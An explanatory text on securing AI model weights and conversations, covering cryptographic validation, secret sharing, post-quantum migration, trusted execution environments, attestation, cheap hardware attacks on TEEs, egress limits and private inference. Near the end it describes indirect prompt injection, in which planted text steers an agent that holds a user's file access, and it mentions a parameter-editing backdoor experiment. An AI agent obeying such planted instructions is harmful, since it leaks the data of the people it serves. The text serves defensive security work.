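Buyers can't easily judge whether a cryptographic module does what its maker promises, so the US government has a testing standard, FIPS 140-3. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and a programme run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart issues a certificate. The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and sound construction, with little physical protection. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show when someone has opened the device. At Level 3, the device must resist opening and erase its keys if someone gets in, and each operator must log in as an individual. Level 4 adds a casing that detects intrusion from any direction and defences against attacks that induce faults.

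Thiergart and colleagues set Level 3 as the minimum for devices that encrypt traffic between an AI developer's sites. They chose it to go beyond the rules for American government clouds, which require validated cryptography but no particular level. They also mention equipment with the NSA's Type 1 certification as a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get it. The *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, explains part of the difference. The NSA certifies each high-assurance device itself and accepts the risk if the user follows its operating rules, backing that buyers of commercial equipment don't get.

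A FIPS 140 certificate covers one version of a cryptographic module in stated configurations. It doesn't cover the program that calls the module, and that program might write the data key to a log file. "FIPS compliant" on a data sheet may mean only that the maker used approved algorithms, so a careful buyer asks for the certificate number and checks the version, the level and whether the certificate is still active. NIST had scheduled the last certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to leave its active list in September 2026.

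### Splitting a key among several people

If a fire destroys the module, staff must be able to restore the master key, but no one should be able to do it alone. Cutting the key in half is a poor solution because each holder then knows half of it, and losing either half makes the key unrecoverable. Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979, which an example with small numbers can illustrate.

Let the secret be 7, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Choose a random number from 0 to 10, say 3, and form the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The shares are points on the line:

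- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Any two points determine a line, and the secret is the line's value at x = 0. The holders of shares 1 and 2 calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. With shares 2 and 3, the slope is 5 − 2 = 3, and the secret is 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Shares 1 and 3 give a slope of −5/2, which is 6/2 = 3 modulo 11, so the secret is again 7.

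One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The holder of share 1 knows that f(1) = 10, but a secret of 0 fits this with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all 11 possibilities. More computing power wouldn't help the holder rule any of them out. Real systems use much larger numbers, and those that require three holders instead of two use a curve with an x² term.

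The scheme protects against loss as well as theft. If each share has a 5% chance of disappearing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing two or more of the three is about 0.7%. But a dishonest holder can hand in a false share. If the second holder reports 4 instead of 2, the first two shares give a secret of 5, and nobody notices until decryption fails, unless they can also check the third holder's share. Combining the shares also recreates the full key, so the machine that does this needs as much protection as the module.

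When a holder leaves, the others can draw a new line through the same secret, such as 7 + 5x, which gives shares of 1, 6 and 0. An old share and a new one don't combine to give 7. But two former holders who kept their old shares can still recover the secret, so after several departures the company should replace the key itself. An outsider may also hold a share, so an oversight body could block or permit access without having the whole key.

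### Agreeing on a key over an open line

A company can load a key into its own storage system in private, but a user's phone and a chatbot's server may share no secret when they first connect, and they have to create one over a connection that others can monitor. Stern (2026) describes the usual sequence in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*. The two sides prove their identities with digital signatures, create a shared secret with public-key methods, and then use that secret as the key for a fast cipher such as AES.

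The classic way to create the secret is Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a small example, both servers openly agree to use powers of 2 modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The first server picks a private number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The second picks 4, computes 2⁴ = 16, and sends the remainder, 5. The first then computes 5³ = 125, and the second computes 8⁴ = 4,096. Both results leave a remainder of 4, so the servers now share the secret 4 without having sent it. An eavesdropper who saw 8 and 5 would have to work out which power of 2 gives 8. That is easy modulo 11 but, as far as anyone has publicly shown, infeasible for an ordinary computer with the much larger numbers used in practice.

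A large enough quantum computer could quickly break the key exchange with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. The same method factors large numbers, which breaks RSA, the other widely used family of public-key systems. It exploits a repeating pattern in these calculations that AES doesn't have, so AES-256 can stay in use. But an attacker who breaks the key exchange also gets the AES key and can read everything that follows.

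Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that can break today's public-key encryption. Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies in June 2026 that one might appear in the coming decade, and ordered them to start replacing the vulnerable methods (Vought, 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). One reason to start early is that an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it later. The risk depends on how long the data stays sensitive. A frontier model's weights may lose most of their commercial value within a few years, but the patient records that a hospital used for training will still be sensitive in 20. Some stored data is at risk too. Backup software often encrypts its data keys with an RSA public key, so that any server can write a backup but only the vault can read it. A thief could keep such a backup until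 a quantum computer can decrypt it.

### Replacing the vulnerable methods

Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and that cryptographers believe quantum computers can't break. NIST has standardised ML-KEM for creating shared secrets and ML-DSA for signatures. The main drawback is that these methods require sending more data. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives the size of an exchange with the middle-sized version of ML-KEM as 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for X25519, a modern form of Diffie–Hellman. That is tiny next to a model file but large enough to disrupt some network equipment.

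Many systems run an old and a new key-exchange method together. Vought describes how this works in TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The client's opening message contains material for both X25519 and ML-KEM. The server answers with its own material for both. Each side then computes two secrets, joins them and derives the session's keys from the result. An attacker has to break both methods to read the traffic. Vought calls such hybrids a useful but "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", because running two methods requires more code and creates more ways to make mistakes.

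The Department of War has ruled out two apparent alternatives. It won't accept quantum key distribution, which sends keys as quantum signals through special links, for securing its systems. Outside high-assurance equipment, it also won't treat as quantum-resistant any keys that both sides have loaded in advance, except in arrangements that date from before 2010. It is generally concerned that a replacement may bring new risks, such as extra points in the network that hold keys.

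Partial upgrades help encryption much more than signatures. Stern points out that if 99% of devices can use the new key exchange, about 98% of conversations are safe, since both ends must have it and 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98. Upgrading 99% of devices to new signatures may achieve almost nothing. Until the organisation stops accepting old credentials, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge one and pose as another device.

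Most signatures can wait a little longer than key exchange, because an attacker can't forge a signature today with a machine that doesn't exist yet. Firmware, the built-in software that starts a device, is an exception. In Thiergart and colleagues' design, an AI chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and it checks the signature with a key fixed in the hardware at the factory. All the chip's other protections depend on that firmware. If the signature method is vulnerable and the chip can't be updated to use a new one, the owner may have to replace the chip, so a data centre that orders hardware now is also choosing how it will check firmware in the 2030s.

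### Two encryptors from different suppliers

Sites that exchange very sensitive data often put a dedicated encryption device at each end of the link. Thiergart and colleagues would require two in a row at each end, from different manufacturers, following an NSA practice known as the Rule of Two. The inner device encrypts the data, and the outer one encrypts it again with a separate key. An attacker who knows of a flaw in the outer device gets only the inner one's encrypted output.

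As with dual authorisation, the second layer adds little protection against a weakness that both layers share. The two manufacturers may use the same open-source library or chip, and one administrator's stolen login may give access to both devices. If both devices use ML-KEM, a mathematical break of ML-KEM defeats both layers. Using two suppliers therefore protects mainly against faulty products. The link can also use a hybrid key exchange to protect against a faulty algorithm.

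Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states. They would forbid direct network links between the zones that hold model weights at different sites. Large amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted disks under guard, which could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

### The deadlines

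American policy has separate timetables for national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks, and for the rest of the federal government. The timetable for national security systems is based on the NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), which prescribes AES-256 and the largest versions of the new standards, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. The timetable for the rest of the government comes from an executive order of June 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the order requires agencies to move high-value systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use.

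| Date | National security systems | Other federal systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must be quantum-resistant | |
| 2030 | All equipment should be capable of the new methods | High-value and high-impact systems use post-quantum key exchange |
| 2031 | All systems should use the new methods | The same systems use post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | | Remaining systems move, subject to risk and available products |

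These are default dates, and some kinds of equipment have their own. atsec's *CNSA compliance to be mandatory starting in 2027* explains that the government's scheme for evaluating commercial security products will require the older CNSA 1.0 from January 2027 and CNSA 2.0 only from January 2028. A buyer in 2027 therefore can't take a completed evaluation as proof that a product is quantum-resistant. For civilian agencies, Vought's memo moves the deadline forward only for priority systems and keeps 2035 for the rest, although The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reported that the June order had moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

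Britain's cyber agency has a slower timetable, which Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* gives as 2028 for planning, 2031 for priority systems and 2035 for completion. A private AI developer that doesn't sell to governments can largely set its own pace. Post-quantum key exchange has spread quickly on the public web, though signatures are further behind. Patton and Schwabe, writing for the network company Cloudflare, reported that over 35% of human web traffic on its network used post-quantum encryption in 2025. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* cites a Cloudflare figure of 73% for December 2026.

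### Anthropic's lattice results

The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. If someone picks a grid point and adds a little random error to it, it is very hard to work out which point they started from. Both standards use structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that makes keys much smaller. Cryptographers have long worried that the pattern might also help an attacker.

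On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the subject, reporting results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One describes a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. Its running time grows far more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks, so it is faster on large enough lattices. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment that the method is much slower than existing attacks at real key sizes and has no practical consequences today. But Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and called the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without the extra structure.

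Anthropic was judging its own discovery, so the outside review carries more weight. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking either ML-KEM or ML-DSA. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) explains the group's reasoning. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, whereas a quantum search for an AES-256 key would need only about 2¹²⁸. The attack's advantage grows with the size of a lattice's individual building blocks. Larger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA gain security by using more blocks, each still of size 256, so moving to a larger version doesn't increase the attack's advantage.

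The group had only two weeks with the results before it published, and it expects improvements to the attack soon. IT-Administrator also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and are slightly faster than cryptographers had thought possible. New public-key designs have been broken late in the review process before. Anthropic's July post gives the example of SIKE, once a candidate in NIST's competition, which was broken in an hour on a laptop. The post also reports that Mythos Preview took 60 hours to weaken HAWK, a signature candidate that had survived two years of expert review. The estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK's smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸.

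Waiting for something safer would still be a mistake. According to The Free Press Journal, Daniele Micciancio, a member of the review group, noted that companies that stop migrating keep using methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports the group's advice to choose the highest security level an application can support, combine methods with different mathematical foundations, and build systems in which a single method is easy to replace. A hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM follows the second recommendation only until a quantum computer can break X25519, which would leave ML-KEM as the only protection. Firmware, the hardest component to replace, is in a better position because CNSA 2.0 prescribes signatures for it that rely on hash functions instead of the lattice mathematics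 now in question.

### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the papers came out, the NSA told owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. The agency had announced post-quantum measures as recently as 1 October, according to NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026), so the shift was already under way. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency asked owners to inventory the cryptography they use, write CNSA 2.0 into purchase contracts, and leave spare memory and processing power for later changes. It also asked them to prioritize firmware signatures and the hardware that checks them. The agency warned that purchasing mistakes "could create persistent vulnerabilities and require costly hardware replacement", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as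 crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA described discoveries by AI companies, along with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement with the White House's cyber director and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, saying that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Both can be right, because the joint statement describes the present risk to everyone, while the NSA was addressing buyers of equipment that will stay in service for a decade or more. The joint statement also does not rule out a narrow immediate threat or a widespread later one.

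The agencies haven't said what the discoveries are. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, notes that the joint statement confirms discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use but doesn't name the systems. Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026) points out that the public statements don't announce a break of RSA-2048, the common size of RSA key, and found no public evidence linking the discoveries to Anthropic's lattice papers. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported in December that Britain's cyber agency had described the discoveries and the papers as separate. On 3 December NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the new standards and said it was working on a faster timetable for retiring the old ones.

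Secrecy is defensible here because naming a weak system before its owners can fix it would help attackers. But a company then can't tell from public information whether its own keys are at risk. Whichever algorithm turns out to be weak, the company needs to know where it uses each one and be able to replace it without rebuilding the system. Vought's memo extends this to key-management hardware, which must handle old and new types of key side by side. A company can test its ability to change algorithms by switching one real link to another algorithm and timing the change.

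Legislators also have to rely on what the agencies and companies choose to tell them. Hours before Anthropic released its papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials on whether advanced AI models could break encryption.

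## Protecting data while the model is running

A server has to decrypt a model's weights and the user's prompt before producing an answer. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged it not yet practical at the scale and speed large models need. So the defender has to control who can reach the memory that holds the decrypted data.

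Several parties may want to control who can see data while a model is running. Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to a model that an AI company runs on rented cloud servers. The AI company wants to hide the model's weights from the hospital and the cloud provider. The hospital wants to hide the notes from both companies, and the cloud provider wants to show its customers that it can see neither the weights nor the notes.

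### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read the memory of every program. If several customers share the server, the hypervisor (the software that divides it among them) can read the memory of them all. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the memory, stops the operating system and hypervisor from reading its contents, switches off debugging tools, and can sign a statement about which code is running. Intel's SGX protects individual programs this way. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out.

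AI models do most of their arithmetic on accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics chips, which are separate from the main processor. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, TEEs could not extend to these chips until 2023. Nvidia's H100 has its own TEE. In the simplest arrangement, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the rest of the server passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the data, re-encrypts it and sends it to the accelerator. This arrangement depends on two TEEs, and a flaw in either can expose the data.

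Thiergart and colleagues think Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, falls short of SL5's requirements because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's TEE. They want accelerators that can block access from the rest of the machine on their own, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. They also say current products can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. An AI company could work around this without the chip maker's help by running only large, pre-checked bundles of operations, but this would complicate its software.

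### Attestation, step by step

A TEE is useful to the owner of the weights only if they can tell it apart from an ordinary server that claims to be one. Attestation is the method for doing so. A recent example is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released in September 2026. It is for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on their own machines. The builder ships the weights encrypted and signs a list of conditions that a machine must meet to get the key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes an exchange that runs roughly as follows:

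1. The protected program on the customer's machine contacts a key broker, a server that controls the decryption key, and asks for a challenge. The broker replies with a value that it will accept only once.
2. The hardware measures the program, which means computing a cryptographic hash of the code and settings it has loaded.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains the challenge, the measurement and a transport key that belongs to this launch of the program. If the builder's conditions require it, the accelerator provides signed evidence too.
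4. The broker follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the chip maker, checks that nobody has revoked them, confirms that the challenge is fresh, and compares the measurement with the approved one.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only that program can open it, and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old statement from a machine that has since changed. The transport key stops them from presenting a genuine statement from one machine and collecting the key to the weights on another. The builder can later withdraw permission, which blocks further releases of the key to the weights. That key can belong to the same hierarchy as any other data key. An outside inspector could use a similar exchange to confirm which model a company is running.

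OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public test suite provides much weaker evidence, because its 91 checks use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the accelerator. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program as one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 checks shows that the reference code follows its own rules, but a buyer still has to test the machine that will hold the weights.

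The measurement in step 2 has to cover the weights too, or a saboteur could swap them without changing the code. Hashing terabytes at every start would be slow. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models in TEEs, instead treats the weights as a read-only disk with a hash tree, a technique Android phones have used since 2013 to check their system files. Software splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in groups until a single root hash remains. A 2-terabyte model in blocks of 4,096 bytes has about 488 million blocks, and a tree that groups 128 hashes at a time has five levels. The machine can then check each block as it reads it, in at most five steps up to the root.

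Checking the root hash catches even very small changes to a model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Any such edit changes the root hash. But if someone planted the backdoor before the builder computed the hash, the altered model passes every check.

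*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of trusted computing as making a correctly constructed program do what it is told. Attestation confirms that the approved program is running, even if that program writes conversations to a log. Someone therefore has to read the code before approving it. RAND's measures for the two highest security levels require the owner to specify, audit and sign in advance all code that runs alongside the weights.

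Attestation also gives little evidence of where a machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google publishes the start-up software for its protected virtual machines. Anyone with suitable Intel hardware could run it in a basement and produce an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre. Microsoft's attestation does identify the machine as part of its cloud, but the hardware signs a measurement of Microsoft's own software layer, and customers can't confirm that this layer matches Microsoft's published source code.

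Users of a private chatbot also need to know that the machine they checked is the one receiving their messages. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attack in which the user verifies a genuine server but encrypts the data to a malicious one, so binding a key to a machine, as in step 3, is apparently hard to get right. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp users.

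### Speed, and models that span many chips

In a 2024 benchmark of the H100, Zhu and colleagues found that Nvidia's protection slowed the system by less than 7% for most typical language-model queries, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data that passes between the processor and the accelerator, while the arithmetic inside the accelerator runs at nearly full speed. The delay matters less as the model grows, because a thousand-word prompt is only a few kilobytes but each word of the answer takes billions of calculations. Other designs have different bottlenecks. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves send all their network traffic through the server that hosts them, and the Ritual engineer found that they slow down severely when traffic is heavy.

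Zhu and colleagues measured the 7% overhead on models that fit on a single accelerator. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for conversations. The accelerators exchange intermediate results for every word they produce, over fast links that someone with access to the rack might tap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their design. Thiergart and colleagues would require the hardware to encrypt all traffic on the links, and the accelerators to authenticate one another without trusting the server around them. The overhead for a frontier model may therefore differ from 7%.

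Developers also run the same model in many places. A thief needs only one complete copy, so, as elsiejang1 points out, the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre in use. Adding a site with older chips can make the weights easier to steal, even if every other site is well protected.

### Attacks on the hardware

TEEs are designed to protect against an attacker who controls the software but can't tamper with the machine. Since 2025, researchers have published four inexpensive attacks that tamper with the machine using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

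The first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, puts the cost of that device at under €50. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the threat to servers with DDR5, the newer generation of memory, using second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. The latest attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), makes a server keep using old data as if it were new. The device costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

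| Attack | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Power to read and change memory that Intel SGX protects |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | An SGX signing key, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Control of virtual machines under Intel TDX and forged attestations, with a more limited effect on AMD |

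A stolen attestation key does more damage than stolen memory contents, because its holder can pass off an unprotected machine as a TEE. Chuang and colleagues signed false attestations for unprotected machines. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran an AI chat service without protection while its security checks still passed. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, someone with such a key could pass the broker's checks and receive the key to the weights. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key, and that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this. The broker can refuse a revoked key, but the chip maker revokes a key only after someone discovers the theft.

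Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside their products' threat models. Intel says it never promised that its memory encryption would stop an attacker who puts a device on the memory connection. It also recommended physically protecting servers and, according to SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM, using an additional encryption feature on some processors. Both companies responded to DDRop in much the same way a year later. Software updates can't fix these weaknesses, so affected servers will have them until their owners replace the hardware.

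The vendors' position is reasonable for a large cloud data centre, because an attacker there has to get equipment past armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, and then attach it to the right server. The Ritual engineer describes this as a loud attack that many people might notice. But Chuang and colleagues found that many services use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust whoever operates the machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to running proprietary models on customers' infrastructure, includes data-centre and support staff among the insiders whose access the design should limit. A technician might have 15 minutes alone with a server, which is about as long as TEE.fail takes.

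The Weight Custody Manifest faces an even harder problem, because it is meant to protect the model from the customer, who may own the building where the server is kept. In that setting, a TEE will stop a curious administrator or a thief who has broken in over the network, but it offers much weaker protection against a customer who is willing to open the server and spend a few hundred dollars.

Some recent attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a team at ETH Zurich misdirected traffic inside an AMD processor while it was starting up. The attack worked every time, and a malicious cloud host could use it to read and alter a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. AMD accepted this one as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates, since its threat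 model treats the cloud host as untrusted. In September 2026, *Mior* broke the same AMD protection by a related route, again using only software. A broker therefore has to keep its list of acceptable firmware versions current, and a developer has to assume that another flaw of this kind will appear.

Several partial remedies are in use or proposed. Some services now accept only particular processors in places they know to be secure. Intel has published a scheme in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a given machine, though the tools weren't yet available when the Ritual engineer wrote. Thiergart and colleagues propose tamper protection around every part of an accelerator that holds readable data. This protection might erase the data when it detects an intrusion. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules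 should reliably show tampering, because nobody can make it tamper-proof. Evidence of tampering would help a model's owner only if someone inspects the machine before the thief has used the weights.

Specialists still think the approach is worth improving. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank possible work on AI security. Confidential computing, the general name for the use of TEEs, ranked fourth in importance, and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for model weights ranked eighth. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells AI security services.

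### Weight enclaves and limits on outgoing data

Even if a chip's protections fail, the facility around it can still slow theft. In the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a weight enclave is an isolated network zone at a single site that contains every system needing direct access to the weights, including the machines for training, answering queries and studying the model's internals. The accelerators inside also have TEE features, so the design combines both protections.

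Only approved code runs in the enclave, and engineers must test and cryptographically sign each program before installing it. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher can't open a session alongside the weights and try things out. This would frustrate researchers, because much of their work is experimentation, so the draft provides a second area on the wider protected network, outside the enclave, where people and AI models can run unreviewed experiments on confined machines. Experiments that need the weights themselves still have to go through testing and signing.

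The enclave's last defence is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data-centre connection, a two-terabyte model could be copied out in about 27 minutes, which is less time than a security team might take to investigate an alarm. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 185 days.

| Outgoing limit | Full model (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
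|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The last column matters because a thief who accepts a somewhat worse model can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Keeping copies of the model at several sites also weakens the limit. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each allows 1 megabit per second, an attacker inside all of them could take a different tenth from each and assemble a full copy in less than 19 days. These times assume that the thief uses the entire connection. A thief who uses only a tenth of the connection, to stay hidden among legitimate traffic, needs ten times as long.

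The limit works even if nobody detects the theft, which is its great advantage over monitoring, but it also restricts legitimate output. One megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens of plain text each second, at four bytes per token, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. That would easily serve a laboratory's own researchers but is far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, and sending out only an experiment's plan for a weaker model to carry out elsewhere. They acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary.

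RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes applying similar principles to a whole building that runs trained models. The design aims for SL5 and divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. One way to build a diode is to run an optical fibre from a transmitter to a receiver, with no transmitter at the receiving end. An intruder who sends something in through a diode can't use the same link to get anything out.

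A chat service sends data in both directions, so it needs at least two one-way links, one for prompts and one for answers. The sender gets no acknowledgement over a one-way link, so its software must handle lost messages another way. Stolen weights could still leave over the outgoing link, disguised as answers. RAND's design relies on formal methods, mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified, to check the rules for passing data between the parts.

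RAND considers the technology ready to use and recommends detailed design and prototypes. But it says that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make such a centre unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that changes its model every few weeks would struggle to keep the software fixed.

### Private conversations and misuse

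A TEE can also hide conversations from the company that runs the model. In this setup, called private inference, the user's device encrypts the prompt so that only an attested program can read it, and the program sends back an encrypted answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare this to an end-to-end encrypted channel with the model. They want customers to be able to verify that the system doesn't save, copy or log their data for later access.

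Protecting data while the model is running lets a hospital or law firm use an outside model without having to trust the provider's staff. The provider also has no archive of conversations that it could train on or a hacker could steal.

But providers also read traffic to find people who use their models for fraud, hacking or worse, and private inference prevents most of this monitoring. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose the same problem. In a joint paper described by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia warn that once customers run a model themselves, the provider's safeguards no longer reach every user, and customers may have to supply their own. Private inference is less extreme because the provider still controls the model. The provider can refuse service and train the model to decline dangerous requests, but it loses the chance to notice when the model fails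 to decline them.

The obvious compromise is to put an automatic misuse detector inside the TEE. It reads each conversation, blocks answers that look dangerous, and sends the provider nothing or only a brief alert. Attestation can show users exactly which detector is running and what it may send out. This preserves a good deal of privacy, but when serious misuse is rare, most alerts will be false. Suppose users hold 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve serious misuse, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 95 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Unless staff can read the flagged conversations, they have no good way to decide which accounts to close. The detector can still block individual answers, although this will annoy some innocent people.

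The attested program could instead release an account's flagged conversations for human review only after three flags in one day. If each account holds ten conversations a day and the detector's errors are independent, an innocent account reaches three flags on about one day in 8 million. With a million accounts, the program would wrongly expose about one user every eight days. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a toxicologist, for example, may ask about poisons all day. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. A provider with access to the conversations might connect those accounts, but a simple counter would not.

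People disagree about these designs largely because they disagree about what dangerous misuse looks like. If a single request is enough to reveal misuse, a detector inside the TEE can do most of the monitoring. If each request looks innocent and only the pattern over weeks or across accounts is alarming, someone has to keep records. A detector also won't recognise kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet, which investigators tend to find by reading requests. Letting users inspect the detector's code gives them a reason to trust it, but also lets attackers practise evading it.

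Business customers can also keep the logs themselves, encrypted under their own keys, and agree by contract to open them if the provider has grounds for suspicion. This works better when a customer's employee may be abusing the system, as at a hospital, than when the customer is the abuser. Another option is for the provider to limit private inference to customers it has vetted, or to models too weak to do serious harm.

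A standard called TRACE could make some of these promises easier to check. OPAQUE (2026) announced it in August with AMD, Intel and others. TRACE produces a signed record of which software ran, which policies governed it, what categories of data it handled and which tools an AI agent used. Without seeing the conversation, a provider could use this record to check whether its misuse detector stayed on throughout a private session, but not whether the detector missed anything.

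## Limiting what AI agents and trained models can read and reveal

Encrypted memory keeps outsiders from reading a model's data, but it doesn't stop an AI agent with legitimate access from putting a secret in an email. Access tiers have to control both what the agent reads and where its output goes. Trained models need separate treatment because they can reveal what they learned in training without opening a file.

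### Why agents strain a tier system

Suppose a manager asks an agent to reply to a supplier. The agent acts with permissions the manager has given it, so it may be able to open every file the manager can. It puts the supplier's email, the manager's calendar and any files it opens into one context, the text the model works from. The access system can record which files went in, but it can't easily trace which of them influenced a given sentence of the reply. The agent may also follow instructions in the text it reads. Attackers can plant instructions there, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, and gain some control over an agent that can open files they can't.

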